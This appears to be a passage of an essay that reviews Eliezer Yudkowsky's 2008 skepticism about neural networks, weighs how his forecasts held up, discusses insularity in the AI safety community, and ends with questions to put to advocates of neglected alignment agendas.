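In 2007 Yudkowsky mocked people outside AI who thought neural networks were a revolutionary new idea, pointing out that they had been saying so for three decades and that there was still no general intelligence. In November 2008 he granted that backpropagation worked well on many practical problems and said it involved deeper mathematics than the logical programs it competed with. He objected to the sales pitch that neural networks must succeed because logical AI had failed. He argued that many failures of one method don't show what will work, and that the long failure of neural networks to produce general intelligence didn't prove anything in particular either.

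That is still a good objection to defending a neglected alignment agenda by listing the failures of current methods.

Yudkowsky also attacked the argument that neural networks should be intelligent because they resemble the brain. In *Failure By Analogy*, he asked why anyone should compare an artificial network to a human brain rather than an earthworm's. Two systems can both have many connected units working in parallel without both being intelligent.

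His clearest statement is *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from December 2008. It lists five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Give a computer an enormous number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a brain and copy it.
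5. Evolve an AI with a vast amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky wrote that such hopes weren't necessarily false, and that the fourth and fifth methods would eventually work. He didn't say that the first would, which is closest to what happened, although the later systems also needed better designs and enormous datasets. He thought people should first gain real insight into intelligence, as chemists had into matter.

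He claimed that resemblance to the brain was a bad reason to expect neural networks to produce general intelligence, but he didn't claim that they never could. He also clearly doubted that more computing power would make up for a lack of understanding.

Readers have argued about this ever since. Under a 2012 repost of the essay, one reader objected that "You can build things you don't understand", because machine learning already produced programs that worked better than any that people could explain. Another later cited the Montgolfier brothers, whose balloon flew even though they wrongly thought that smoke lifted it.

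Yudkowsky's defenders say he was criticising bad arguments and advertising, not the networks themselves, which is true of several passages. They also say he may have kept quiet about a dangerous technology. This is hard to believe, because he could have said nothing instead of criticising the networks, or published a coded prediction and revealed it later. Critics reply that whether neural networks would work was perhaps the most important question in the field, and that anyone reading his essays in 2008 would have been left expecting the networks to fail.

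The critics are closer to right about how well the essays predicted where AI was going. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected adding transformer layers to take it, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. That prediction was later and narrower than those in the essays, but it was wrong in the same direction.

His worry about safety has held up much better. In another work from 2008, he warned that neural networks were opaque and that their inventors weren't thinking about how to make a powerful AI safe. He feared that the field would develop mature techniques that could build a dangerous AI but not a safe one. Researchers still can't fully explain how a large network reaches its answers. His record illustrates why a wrong forecast about what will work doesn't refute someone's views on what will be safe, although it is a reason to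 check any reasoning behind both.

### How contrarians missed the same direction

Many others shared Yudkowsky's view of neural networks in 2008. Branwen, who later championed scaling, recalls that nearly everyone on the forum who looked at neural networks thought they were very far from general intelligence, and that their best results at the time were on things like handwritten digits. He makes an exception for Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, but says that even Legg expected too much from neuroscience.

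Some readers questioned the idea that AI needed a deep insight first. In the comments under Yudkowsky's December essay, one warned that some systems are just a mass of details, and asked how often AI had produced powerful insights so far. Another said that serious researchers had moved on from the old arguments, and recommended the work of Andrew Ng at Stanford. Ng later helped lead the Google project whose network learned to recognise cats. Yudkowsky agreed that much of the field had moved on, but still looked to a better theory of intelligence for progress.

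A community outside the mainstream can still overlook the same things as the mainstream. MIRI's supporters and most machine learning researchers both preferred methods they could analyse mathematically. The researchers wanted guarantees about error and MIRI wanted guarantees about goals, neither of which neural networks offered.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual world, which freed them from some of academia's baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is regular contact with people who have different starting assumptions. Wentworth's separate community of physicists would face the same problem, because any protection it gave good ideas from hostile reviewers would extend equally to bad ones.

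### Questions for an advocate

Before comparing an agenda with neural networks, its advocate should be able to answer these questions:

1. Why do so few people work on it? The answer should name a cause, such as missing data or a misleading benchmark, and give evidence that this cause matters more than a lack of good results.
2. Which result would impress someone who dislikes the whole approach? For convolutional networks in 1998, it was a machine that read cheques.
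3. Who designed the test, and how did the best simple alternative do on it?
4. Do the results improve with larger models, more data or more time, and do they improve faster than the alternative's?
5. What would one more researcher do in the next year? If the agenda is waiting for a new technology, would it be better to fund that technology first?
6. What result would persuade its supporters to stop? Without an answer, persistence can't distinguish the agenda from Cyc.
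7. If nobody can measure success yet, what could people build to measure it, and would the agenda's supporters accept a bad score?
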